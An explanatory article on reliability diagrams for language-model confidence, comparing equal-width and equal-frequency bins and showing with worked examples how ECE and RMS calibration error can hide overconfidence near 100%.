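# Reliability diagrams with equal-frequency bins, and how they show overconfidence at high confidence

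## What a reliability diagram plots

A reliability diagram is a graph that compares the probabilities a forecaster gives with how often the forecast events happen. Weather services have long used it to check forecasts such as "70% chance of rain". Machine-learning researchers now use it for large language models, which can attach a probability to each answer. If a model attaches 90% to a thousand answers and 900 of them are right, users can trust the 90% figure. If only 700 are right, people who rely on that figure will see three times as many errors as they expected.

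The diagram compares predicted probability with observed accuracy separately within each probability range, so it can show that a model is well calibrated around 60% but badly calibrated around 99%. The upper end matters most for language models, because most of their answers fall in that range.

### Calibration

Take a question, a model's answer to it, and a number from 0 to 1 for the probability that the answer is right. That number is the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that its confidence takes,

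P(right | confidence = p) = p.

The bar means "given", so among all answers with confidence p, a share p are right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of how well people judge probabilities, gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of .8 to a set of statements. That person is well calibrated if 80% of the statements prove true, overconfident if only 70% do, and underconfident if 95% do.

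One wrong answer given with 0.7 confidence doesn't show that the confidence was misplaced, since three in ten such answers should be wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues contrast this with a judge who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, where the judge's probabilities are clearly wrong if only 25 of the propositions turn out to be true.

The definition requires many answers with exactly the same confidence, and often there are none. If a forecaster uses only multiples of 10%, we can collect the forecasts at 70% and count how many came true. But Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) point out in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* that statistical and machine-learning models can output any value between zero and one, and typically no two values are the same. If only one answer has a confidence of 0.9137, its observed frequency is either 0 or 1, which is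 useless for estimating how often answers with confidence near 0.91 are correct.

The usual remedy is to pool answers with similar confidence values into a bin and compute the share that are right. This share estimates the conditional frequency in the definition. The estimate is reliable only if the bin holds enough answers and the true frequency is roughly constant across it. Wider bins hold more answers, but the true frequency is likely to vary more within them. Bins can cover equal ranges of confidence or hold equal numbers of answers, and much of the disagreement about these diagrams comes from that choice.

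### The axes, the diagonal and the counts

A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point or bar, with the bin's mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy, the share of its answers that were right, on the vertical axis. A diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) marks perfect calibration. A point below the diagonal shows overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than mean confidence, and a point above it shows underconfidence. Suppose a bin has 200 answers with a mean confidence of 0.96, and 172 of them are right. Its accuracy is 0.86, so the gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.10, and the point lies that far below the diagonal.

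Some diagrams place each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the mean confidence. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, warn that this can shift a point sideways by up to half the bin's width. At high confidence, the shift can hide overconfidence. For example, if every answer in a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 has confidence 0.99 and 95% are right, the group is overconfident, but plotting it at the bin's centre, 0.95, puts it exactly on the diagonal.

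The same survey replots an early data set, 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck tabulated in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49% (53%), so that point is above the diagonal. Rain followed 6 of the 18 forecasts between 30 and 39% (33%), so that point is just below it. Most of the forecasts were somewhat too low.

The top two ranges in Hallenbeck's table contain only one forecast each, one between 80 and 89% and one above 90%. It rained both times, so the graph shows both points at 100%, and they look as reliable as the point based on 31 forecasts between 20 and 29%. But even if it rained on only half of a forecaster's "above 90%" days, a single such forecast would produce the same top point half the time.

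A reliability diagram should come with a histogram of how many answers fall in each bin. Dimitriadis and colleagues say the histogram traditionally accompanies the plot, and some researchers print the counts beside the points or scale the points by them. With language models, the bins with few answers are often on the left, at low confidence. A large dip at 0.3 may be based on a handful of answers, while the last bin contains thousands.

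### Which event the vertical axis counts

So far, the diagrams have counted how often the answer was right. Many diagrams instead count how often the outcome was "yes", and the two kinds look alike. Lichtenstein and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In what they call the half-range method, a person picks an answer and then gives the probability that it is correct, which cannot sensibly be below .5. In the full-range method, the person gives the probability of an alternative fixed in advance, such as "liqueur", so any value from 0 to 1 makes sense.

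A forecast of 5% for "yes" is a highly confident forecast of "no", so a yes/no diagram shows high confidence at both ends. Points below the diagonal therefore indicate overconfidence only on the right-hand side. Silva Filho and colleagues describe overconfidence as points above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, and underconfidence as the reverse. For example, if "yes" happens in 15% of the cases forecast at 5%, the forecaster was too sure of "no", and the point (0.05, 0.15) lies above the diagonal. Plotting the same cases by confidence in "no" gives the point (0.95, 0.85), which lies below the diagonal.

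Converting every forecast into confidence in the more likely outcome can also lose information. For example, a model that overestimates the probability of "yes" might make equal numbers of 5% and 95% forecasts, which come true 0% and 90% of the time. On the yes/no diagram, both points fall below the line. After conversion, they merge into one group with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.95, so the diagram no longer shows the bias towards "yes".

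Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had five language models forecast the outcomes of 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. All five models overestimated the chance of "yes", with average forecasts from 37 to 42%, while about 29% of the questions resolved "yes".

The two diagrams plot different events, so they can differ while both are correct, and they differ more when there are more than two possible answers. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 30 made-up predictions over three classes. When the event is "the case belongs to class 1", the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds 7 cases with a mean probability of 0.77, and 29% of them belong to class 1. When the event is "the top-ranked class was right", the same bin holds 11 cases with a mean probability of 0.75 and an accuracy of 45%.

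The confidence has to refer to the same event as the vertical axis. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) state this for language models as an alignment rule, under which the confidence score and the right-or-wrong label must concern the same answer by the model to the same question. A researcher can easily break this rule by marking the model's own answer right or wrong but computing the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer in the data set. In one of Kim and Kang's set-ups, that substitution lowered the score by 0.458 on average.

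### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A weather forecaster announces a probability, but a researcher has to choose how to get one from a language model. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) divides the methods into three families.

The first is token probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that an answer does not score lower just because it is long.

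The second is verbalized confidence. The prompt asks the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, and the researcher uses the number the model writes.

The third is agreement among repeated samples. The researcher puts the same question to the model several times and, in the simplest version, uses the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence. Four samples allow only the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 1.

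Hybrids exist too. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the verbalized confidence over all samples that share the majority answer. The same paper also computes a confidence from the probabilities P(d) that the model assigns to the digits 0 to 9 when it is about to state how sure it is:

c = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05).

The largest value this formula can give is 0.95, when all the probability falls on the digit 9, so no answer can appear to the right of 0.95 on the diagram. The scale therefore partly determines how far a set of points reaches towards 100%.

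A token probability is the probability of a piece of text given the text before it, and it need not equal the probability that the text is right. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), however, argues roughly that token probability is the model's real confidence and the verbalized number is a report of it. Its reasons are that token probabilities come directly from the distribution the model has learned and do not depend on the model's ability to describe its own uncertainty.

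Kim and Kang measured how much the prompt affects a model's token scores. They took five open models and four question-answering data sets, held every answer and its label fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer. After a bare question, the mean token score was 0.149, and it fell below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and data set. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the mean was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20. The same answers therefore looked underconfident under one prompt and overconfident under the other. These models were fairly small, but the prompt also had this effect in four larger ones. This makes a diagram labelled only "model confidence" hard to interpret.

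### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

If a model gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal, at (0.7, 0.7). This model is perfectly calibrated. A model that always gave 99% confidence and was right 95% of the time would be more accurate but worse calibrated. The first model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so its confidence can't help someone decide which answers to double-check.

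The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), makes the separation exact. Bosse and colleagues use a standard decomposition of it:

Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, fₖ their mean confidence, oₖ their accuracy and ō the overall accuracy. The identity is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence. The first term measures miscalibration from the gaps in the diagram. The second, often called refinement or resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between bins, and a larger value is better. The third depends only on overall accuracy.

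For the constant model the terms are 0, 0 and 0.21, so its Brier score is 0.21. A second perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to half its answers and 50% to the other half. It is also 70% accurate, but its refinement is 0.04, so its score improves to 0.17. On the diagram, both models have every point on the diagonal and differ only in how spread out the points are.

One model can be better calibrated than another but have worse refinement. On the forecasting questions of Bosse and colleagues, with "yes" as the event, GPT-5 Mini had a slightly smaller calibration error than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but worse refinement (0.067 against 0.076) and a worse Brier score (0.155 against 0.149).

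Calibration is also easier to repair than resolution. If a model always gives 95% and is right 70% of the time, relabelling every 95% as 70% makes it calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, say that statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue that calibration scores should not be used to test expertise at all, because a forecaster can always make them arbitrarily small. That seems right for ranking forecasters, but someone deciding whether to act on a stated 99% still needs to know how often such answers are wrong.

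### Origins in weather forecasting

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to each weather prediction to show how certain it was. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, which gave researchers very large sets of forecasts to check. Silva Filho and colleagues trace plots of this type back to 1963, but the usual citation for the diagram is Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), which found that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities. DeGroot and Fienberg supplied the theory in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983). They characterized a forecaster by two functions: how often the forecaster gives each probability x, and how often it rains when the forecast is x. The diagram's histogram shows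 the first function and its points show the second.

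## Building the diagram with equal-width and with equal-frequency bins

Both kinds of diagram start from the same list of N answers. Each answer has a confidence between 0 and 1 and a mark of 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong. The diagrams differ only in where the researcher cuts the list into bins.

### Equal-width bins

1. Choose the number of bins, B.
2. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into B ranges of width 1/B. With ten bins these are 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on up to 0.9 to 1.0.
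3. Put each answer into the range that contains its confidence.
4. In every bin that holds at least one answer, average the confidences and average the marks. The average mark is the bin's accuracy.
5. Plot one point per bin, at its mean confidence and accuracy.

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, note that B is usually 10, 15 or 20, and that researchers do not agree on how many bins to use or where to place them.

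Step 3 needs a rule for answers whose confidence falls exactly on a bin edge. Kängsepp and colleagues put them in the higher bin (and 1.0 itself in the last one), while Silva Filho and colleagues list example ranges that put them in the lower bin. The choice hardly matters for a model that outputs many decimals. But a language model may write "90%" hundreds of times, and the rule then determines whether all those answers go in the top bin or the one below it.

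### Equal-frequency bins

1. Choose the number of bins, B.
2. Sort the N answers by confidence, from lowest to highest.
3. Cut the sorted list after every N/B answers.
4. Average the confidences and the marks in each bin, as before.
5. Plot one point per bin, as before.

The edges of equal-frequency bins depend on the data, so the bins are narrow where many answers have similar confidence and wide where few do. The procedure works best when few answers share the same confidence value, because otherwise an edge can separate answers with identical confidence.

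The number of answers, N, often doesn't divide evenly by the number of bins, B. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) lets the bin sizes differ by at most one, so 1,003 answers in ten bins would make seven bins of 100 and three of 101. *AssertBench* (2025), a benchmark of self-assertion in language models, instead fixes the bin size at 50, so the number of bins depends on the number of answers.

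Bins with equal counts make the points about equally noisy, but not if some answers have more weight than others, as in a survey that weights its respondents. For weighted data, Tygert (2024), in *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index*, chooses the bin edges so that the ratio Σw²/(Σw)², where w is the weight of an observation, is about the same in every bin. If all the weights are equal, this ratio is 1 divided by the number of observations in the bin, so the bins have about equal counts.

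### Why the point belongs at the mean confidence

Suppose a calibrated model gives ten answers with confidence 0.91 and thirty with confidence 0.99, all in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. We should expect 9.1 + 29.7 = 38.8 of the forty to be right, an accuracy of 0.97. The mean confidence is also 0.97, because it is the same sum divided by forty. This holds for any bin and any mixture of confidences inside it, so a calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal wherever the bin edges are, apart from random variation.

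Plotting each bin at its midpoint can hide overconfidence, as in the earlier example, and can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. The same forty answers would look two percentage points underconfident if plotted at 0.95. Silva Filho and colleagues give an extreme case with two bins that meet at 0.5. A model makes one forecast of 0 and one of 1, and both are correct, but the midpoint plot shows each as 25 percentage points off.

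Some tools still plot each bin at its midpoint. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, a plotting page from the US weather and ocean agency, groups forecasts into 10% intervals and plots them at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. This distorts the plot little if the forecasts are spread evenly within each interval, but it can distort it a lot with equal-frequency bins, because some of them are very wide. For example, a bin with edges at 0 and 0.88 whose mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70 is calibrated, but its midpoint is 0.44, so the plot would show it as 26 points underconfident.

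Bars cause a similar problem even when they are calculated correctly. A bar covers the whole width of its bin, so readers tend to compare its top with the diagonal near the middle of the bin. Kängsepp and colleagues describe a bar for the bin from 0 to 0.1 with a height of 0.08, where the mean prediction was only 0.02, a gap of six percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model with a mean prediction of 0.08 would produce an identical bar. They propose tilting the top of each bar by 45 degrees, parallel to the diagonal, and setting its height so that its distance from the diagonal equals the gap everywhere in the bin. Plain points at the mean confidence show the same gap and are simpler to draw.

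### ECE and RMS calibration error

Researchers often reduce the diagram to one number. The usual one is the expected calibration error, the average size of the gap with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. In the notation of the Brier decomposition, where bin k holds nₖ answers with mean confidence fₖ and accuracy oₖ, it is

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) · |fₖ − oₖ|.

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end:

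RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₖ/N) · (fₖ − oₖ)² ).

The sum under the root is the first term of that decomposition. Kängsepp and colleagues credit the ECE to Naeini and colleagues in 2015. They prefer to read the E as "estimated", because calculating the true error would require knowing the accuracy at each exact confidence value, not just in each bin.

Squaring the gaps gives large ones more influence. If two bins of equal size have gaps of 0 and 10 points, the ECE is 5 points and the RMS error is 7.1. If both gaps are 5 points, both measures are 5. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which reports both measures under slightly different names, notes that the ECE is a lower bound on the RMS error.

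Neither formula keeps the sign of the gap. A model that is overconfident by 5 points everywhere gets the same score as one that is underconfident by 5 points everywhere, so a high ECE alone is not evidence of overconfidence. Identifying overconfidence requires the diagram, or at least the signed gaps.

The choice of bins also affects how easily a reader can see the ECE in the diagram. With equal-frequency bins, every point has weight 1/B, so the ECE is the plain average of the vertical distances to the diagonal, which one can roughly estimate by eye. With equal-width bins, a point that represents 900 answers can sit beside one that represents 25 and have 36 times its weight.

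### The same 1,000 answers drawn both ways

An invented set of 1,000 answers shows how much the cut can matter. The 100 answers with the lowest confidence are perfectly calibrated: 25 each at 0.56, 0.64, 0.76 and 0.84, of which 14, 16, 19 and 21 are right. The other 900 all have confidence above 0.9. In order of confidence, they form nine groups of a hundred:

- Three groups have mean confidence 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, with 97 right in each.
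- Three have mean confidence 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, with 96 right in each.
- Three have mean confidence 0.993, 0.995 and 0.997, with 92 right in each.

So within the top 900, the model is right less often as it becomes more confident. Ten equal-width bins give this:

| Confidence range | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 (five bins) | 0 | – | – | – |
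| 0.5 to 0.6 | 25 | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 25 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 25 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 25 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 900 | 0.965 | 0.950 | +1.5 |

Half the bins are empty. Four of the five plotted points lie on the diagonal, and the last lies just below it. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.015 = 0.0135, and the RMS calibration error is 0.014. Most readers would call this model well calibrated. If the points were plotted at their bin midpoints, it would look perfect, since the top bin's midpoint and accuracy are both 0.95.

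Ten equal-frequency bins, with 100 answers in each, give a different table:

| Bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.97 | −5.0 |
| 3 | 0.930 | 0.97 | −4.0 |
| 4 | 0.940 | 0.97 | −3.0 |
| 5 | 0.960 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.970 | 0.96 | +1.0 |
| 7 | 0.980 | 0.96 | +2.0 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.92 | +7.3 |
| 9 | 0.995 | 0.92 | +7.5 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.92 | +7.7 |

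With equal-frequency bins, the nine bins above 0.9 have gaps from −5 to +7.7 points. The ECE is 0.0375, almost three times as large as with equal-width bins, and the RMS error is 0.047, more than three times as large. The model, its answers and the formulas are unchanged. The wide top bin had averaged underconfident and overconfident answers together, so their gaps mostly cancelled.

The second table is much more informative for someone using this model. It shows that answers with a stated confidence of about 99.5% are wrong 8% of the time, sixteen times as often as that confidence implies.

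The equal-frequency diagram also has disadvantages. It combines the four groups at the low end into one point at (0.70, 0.70). If 21 of the answers at 0.56 had been right and only 14 of those at 0.84, that point would be in the same place, while the equal-width diagram would show two large errors. The nine informative points are also hard to see. On an axis 10 centimetres long, they all fall within 8 millimetres, so the diagram needs a second panel that enlarges the range from 0.9 to 1.0.

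These numbers were chosen to make the contrast large. The two versions can be close on data without much miscalibration. *Expected Calibration Error (ECE) and Maximum Calibration Error (MCE)*, a documentation page for the Python package calzone, compares them on 10,000 simulated predictions from a well-calibrated model, with ten bins each way. When the event is "the top-ranked class was right", the ECE is 0.0096 with equal widths and 0.0095 with equal counts. When the event is "the case belongs to class 1", the ECE is 0.0121 with equal widths and 0.0087 with equal counts. The largest gap in any single bin differs more in that second case, at 0.048 with equal widths and 0.023 with equal counts, probably because some of the equal-width bins hold few predictions.

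### From deciles of risk to language processing

Statisticians used equal-frequency grouping before machine-learning researchers did. Hosmer and Lemeshow (1980) proposed a test for logistic regression, a standard model for predicting yes/no outcomes such as whether a patient falls ill, in *Goodness of fit tests for the multiple logistic regression model*. The test sorts cases by predicted probability, divides them into groups, and compares the predicted and observed number of events in each group. When there are ten groups of equal size, statisticians call them "deciles of risk".

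The test statistic uses the same gaps as the diagram. Each group contributes

nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² / (fₖ(1 − fₖ)),

where f and o are now the predicted and observed frequencies of the event. The division makes a gap of a given size count for much more near 0 or 1 than in the middle. That seems sensible, since being wrong 8% of the time is a far worse failure for a forecast of 99.7% than for one of 90%. But it also makes the test fragile there. Hosmer, Hosmer and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Logistic Regression Model*, explain that its usual p-value depends on large expected counts in every cell, and mention five as a typical minimum. A hundred answers at 0.997 have an expected 0.3 errors. It would take about 1,700 such answers to expect five.

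The same paper shows that specifying ten equal-sized groups does not fully determine the bins. Hosmer and colleagues fitted one model to records of 189 births, 59 of them with low birth weight, in six statistical packages. All six packages produced the same coefficients but different values of the decile statistic, from 11.83 to 18.11, with p-values from 0.159 to 0.020. Only one package would have led a researcher to reject the model at the 5% level. The values differed because the packages used different algorithms to choose the cutpoints. Ties did not cause the differences, because the researchers had removed them by adding small random amounts to the mothers' ages and weights. With about 19 births per group, moving a case or two across an edge can change the result.

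*Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) used bins with equal numbers of examples to correct probabilities rather than plot them. A naive Bayes classifier assumes that the features of an example are independent within each class. They usually aren't, so the classifier counts overlapping evidence more than once and its scores end up too close to 0 or 1. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the training examples by score, divided them into ten equal groups and recorded the bin edges. They then gave each new example a probability equal to the share of positive training examples in its bin. Applied to the invented answers above, this procedure would replace 0.997 with 0.92. It can output at most ten different probabilities, but they accepted this loss of detail to get more stable estimates.

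Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, brought the grouping to the evaluation of language software, under the name "adaptive binning". Models in that field, they wrote, give very skewed scores, with many near 0 or 1. Equal-width bins then leave few predictions in the middle of the range, and the points there jump about. Their algorithm takes a target bin size β instead of a number of bins:

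1. Sort the N pairs of prediction and label by prediction, in ascending order.
2. Give the k-th pair the bin number ⌊(k − 1)/β⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. The first β pairs go into bin 1, the next β into bin 2, and so on.
3. If the last bin has fewer than β pairs, merge it with the one before.
4. In each bin, compute the mean prediction and the share of positive labels.
5. Compute the RMS calibration error from these, weighting each bin by its size.

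Step 3 matters at high confidence because the answers are sorted by ascending confidence, so any left over go into the top bin. That bin can hold nearly twice as many answers as any other. For example, 398 answers with β = 40 fill nine bins and leave 38 over, so the top bin holds 78 answers, about a fifth of the set.

The statistical argument for equal-frequency bins is about the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a bin's accuracy. For a bin of β predictions with true frequency p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/β), which is at most 0.5/√β. Equal counts therefore give every bin the same upper limit. In the invented example, that limit is 5 percentage points for each equal-frequency bin, and a bin that is 97% right has a standard error of only 1.7 points. With equal-width bins, the standard errors are 7 to 10 points in the four small bins and 0.7 points in the large one.

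Nguyen and O'Connor compared the two kinds of bins using a model that predicts whether a word is a noun. Equal-width bins, whether 0.02 or 0.1 wide, gave curves with wide confidence intervals in places, while equal-frequency bins of 1,000 predictions gave narrow intervals throughout. They then used bins of 5,000 predictions to compare two classifiers that predict from the words of a tweet whether it originally contained a smiley. Naive Bayes classified slightly better than logistic regression (an F-1 score of 73.8% against 72.9%) but had a higher RMS calibration error (0.105 against 0.041). Both models' probabilities were too low at the bottom of the range and too high at the top.

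The method's weak point was that nobody knew how to choose the bin size fairly. Bins that are too large smooth the curve and make calibration look better than it is, while bins that are too small make it look worse.

Their main complaint was that few predictions fell in the middle of the range, and recent papers on language models give a similar reason for using equal-frequency bins. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that take audio as input, uses them because equal-width bins can be nearly empty where answers are rare. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same point about four-option multiple-choice questions, where a good model gives very few answers with confidence below 0.25. It sets the number of bins to the larger of 5 and ⌈log₂N + 1⌉, where N is the number of questions, which gives 11 bins for its 1,000 questions.

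The invented example shows a different benefit of equal-frequency bins. They are wider where answers are rare, but they are also narrower where answers are common, which is probably more important for a model with nine tenths of its answers above 0.9.

### One name, two bin rules

Researchers who report RMS calibration error usually use bins with a fixed number of answers, but the name of the score is not enough to confirm this. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* put about 100 samples in each bin. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on making image classifiers more robust, also used bins of 100 and contrasted them with the 15 equal-width bins in other work.

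*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a widely used test of hard questions for language models, reports an RMS calibration error using the implementation from Hendrycks and colleagues. Two later papers describe that measure differently. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 proof problems in theoretical computer science, follows the exam and runs the released implementation with β = 40. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the exam's measure as using 20 equal-width bins.

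β is the bin size both in Nguyen and O'Connor's algorithm and in the code that *AssertBench* prints, so the released implementation very likely cuts by count, and the description with 20 equal-width bins looks like a different measure under the same name. Anyone comparing RMS calibration errors between papers should check the bin rule first, and the bin size as well.

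## How the choice of bins hides or reveals overconfidence near 100%

### Cancellation inside a bin

A bin's gap is the average of the gaps of the answers inside it, so overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin offset each other. In the top equal-width bin of the 1,000-answer example, the gaps of the overconfident groups added up to 25.5 points and the gaps of the underconfident groups added up to −12 points, so the average over the nine groups was 1.5 points.

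A single wide bin can hide overconfidence even in an ordinary model. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time at every confidence level above 0.9. It is underconfident at 0.92 and overconfident at 0.99, but if its mean confidence in that range is 0.95, a single bin covering the range falls exactly on the diagonal.

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) warn in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that cancellation can bring the measured error close to zero, though it may not be strong enough to make a terribly calibrated model look perfect. The more practical problem they raise is that when one method has a lower ECE than another, a researcher can't tell from the ECE alone whether calibration improved or more of the error cancelled. In *Calibrate*, a paper on an interactive plotting tool, Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) call the same problem "competing bin effects" and say that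 it is common in practice.

Cancellation also interferes with attempts to correct the model. Someone who saw only the 1.5-point gap might subtract 1.5 points from all 900 confidences. The answers at 0.92, already 5 points too low, would then be 6.5 points too low, and those at 0.995 would still be 6 points too high. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) works through a similar toy case, where the corrected probability is a weighted average of two regions' frequencies and matches neither. Narrower bins would help there, but they need more data.

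Narrower bins separate opposite errors only if the errors occur at different confidence values. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tests a model that chooses among options supplied by the caller and returns a probability for each. The model's pooled diagram lies close to the diagonal, but the model is underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five options and overconfident by 0.22 on questions with eleven or more. Where both kinds of question receive the same confidence, binning by confidence can't separate them, so each kind needs its own diagram. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) reports a similar problem across languages, where similar ECE values can come from consistent overprediction, consistent underprediction, or opposite errors in different languages that partly cancel.

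### A lower bound on the ECE

However a researcher cuts the list, each answer falls into exactly one bin. If we weight each bin's signed gap by its share of the answers and add them up, the bins drop out:

Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ) = f̄ − ō,

where f̄ is the mean confidence over all N answers and ō is the overall accuracy. The ECE adds up the same terms without their signs. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

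ECE = Σ (nₖ/N)|fₖ − oₖ| ≥ |f̄ − ō|.

The ECE equals the bound when no two bins have gaps of opposite sign. Otherwise, it exceeds the bound by twice the weighted total size of the positive gaps or of the negative gaps, whichever is smaller.

In the 1,000-answer example, the mean confidence is 0.9385 and the accuracy is 0.925, so no choice of bins can give an ECE below the difference, 0.0135. The equal-width bins give exactly 0.0135 because none of their gaps is negative. The three negative gaps in the equal-frequency diagram contribute 0.012 after weighting, so its ECE is higher, at 0.0135 + 2 × 0.012 = 0.0375.

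If a model is overconfident in every bin of both diagrams, equal-width and equal-frequency bins give the same ECE, but the diagrams can look very different. The equal-width diagram might show a single low point for everything above 0.9, while the equal-frequency diagram shows how the overconfidence grows between 0.9 and 1.0.

On a reliability diagram, the lower bound is the vertical distance to the diagonal from the point that marks the mean confidence and mean accuracy of all the answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, marks this point with a black cross. Statisticians who work on risk prediction check the same two averages under the name "calibration-in-the-large", as *Towards reliable predictive analytics* (2023) explains.

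For some models, the ECE is almost equal to the bound. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) asked Apple's on-device language model factual questions and had it state its confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 98.8, and the values hardly varied. The ECE was 70.1 points, which fits an accuracy of about 29%, and different bins could hardly have changed it. Pandey and colleagues call the large ECE "partly mechanical" for this reason and put more weight on discrimination. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 47% of the time (counting ties as half), slightly worse than guessing.

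*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports every bin, so readers can check the bound themselves. Its table covers five models' forecasts on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, using ten equal-width bins. For GPT-5.2-XHigh, every occupied bin has a positive gap, and the difference between the two averages, 0.798 − 0.404, matches the reported ECE of 0.395 to within rounding. For Claude Opus 4.5, some gaps are positive and others negative. Its averages differ by only 0.039, but its ECE is 0.120, so different bins could change that score considerably.

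The arithmetic is correct, but GPT-5.2-XHigh's gaps probably compare its confidence in its chosen answer with how often questions resolved "yes". The column labelled accuracy adds up to 121 questions for both models, although Nel gives their accuracies as 65.3% and 69.3%, so it appears to count "yes" resolutions. The prompt asked for confidence in "yes", but GPT-5.2-XHigh gave only one figure below 50%, so it seems to have reported confidence in whichever answer it chose. Nel also gives the model's average confidence as 80.1%, against its accuracy of 65.3%. These figures imply an ECE of at least 0.148 when confidence is compared with whether the chosen answer was right, which is still substantial overconfidence but far less than 0.395.

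The bound can also help explain why two binning rules disagree. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed the ECE of language models on a multiple-choice test with ten equal-width and ten equal-frequency bins and found differences of up to 0.037. It attributes these differences to the models' stated confidences clustering on a few round numbers. Whatever the cause of a difference, at least one of the two diagrams must contain both positive and negative gaps, because otherwise both scores would equal the bound.

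The RMS calibration error has the same lower bound but reaches it only if every bin has the same gap. Merging the two equal bins from the earlier example, which have gaps of 0 and 10 points, leaves the ECE unchanged but lowers the RMS error from 7.1 to 5 points. A benchmark that reports RMS error can therefore give the same model different scores under different bins, even if the model is overconfident everywhere.

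### Splitting and merging bins

Splitting a bin can raise the ECE on a given set of answers but can't lower it, because of the triangle inequality. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins splits every bin in two, so the ECE can't fall. Going from 10 to 15 can lower it, because some of the new bins straddle old edges and combine answers that were in separate bins.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that using more bins revealed a higher calibration error on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, whether the bins had equal counts or equal widths. It measured this error on 25,000 images. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image set, it used 8,000 test images, and the error bars were too large to draw a conclusion.

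*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that, with unlimited data, any binned measure underestimates the true calibration error. With limited data, chance gaps between confidence and accuracy can raise the score, so a higher score from more bins isn't necessarily more accurate.

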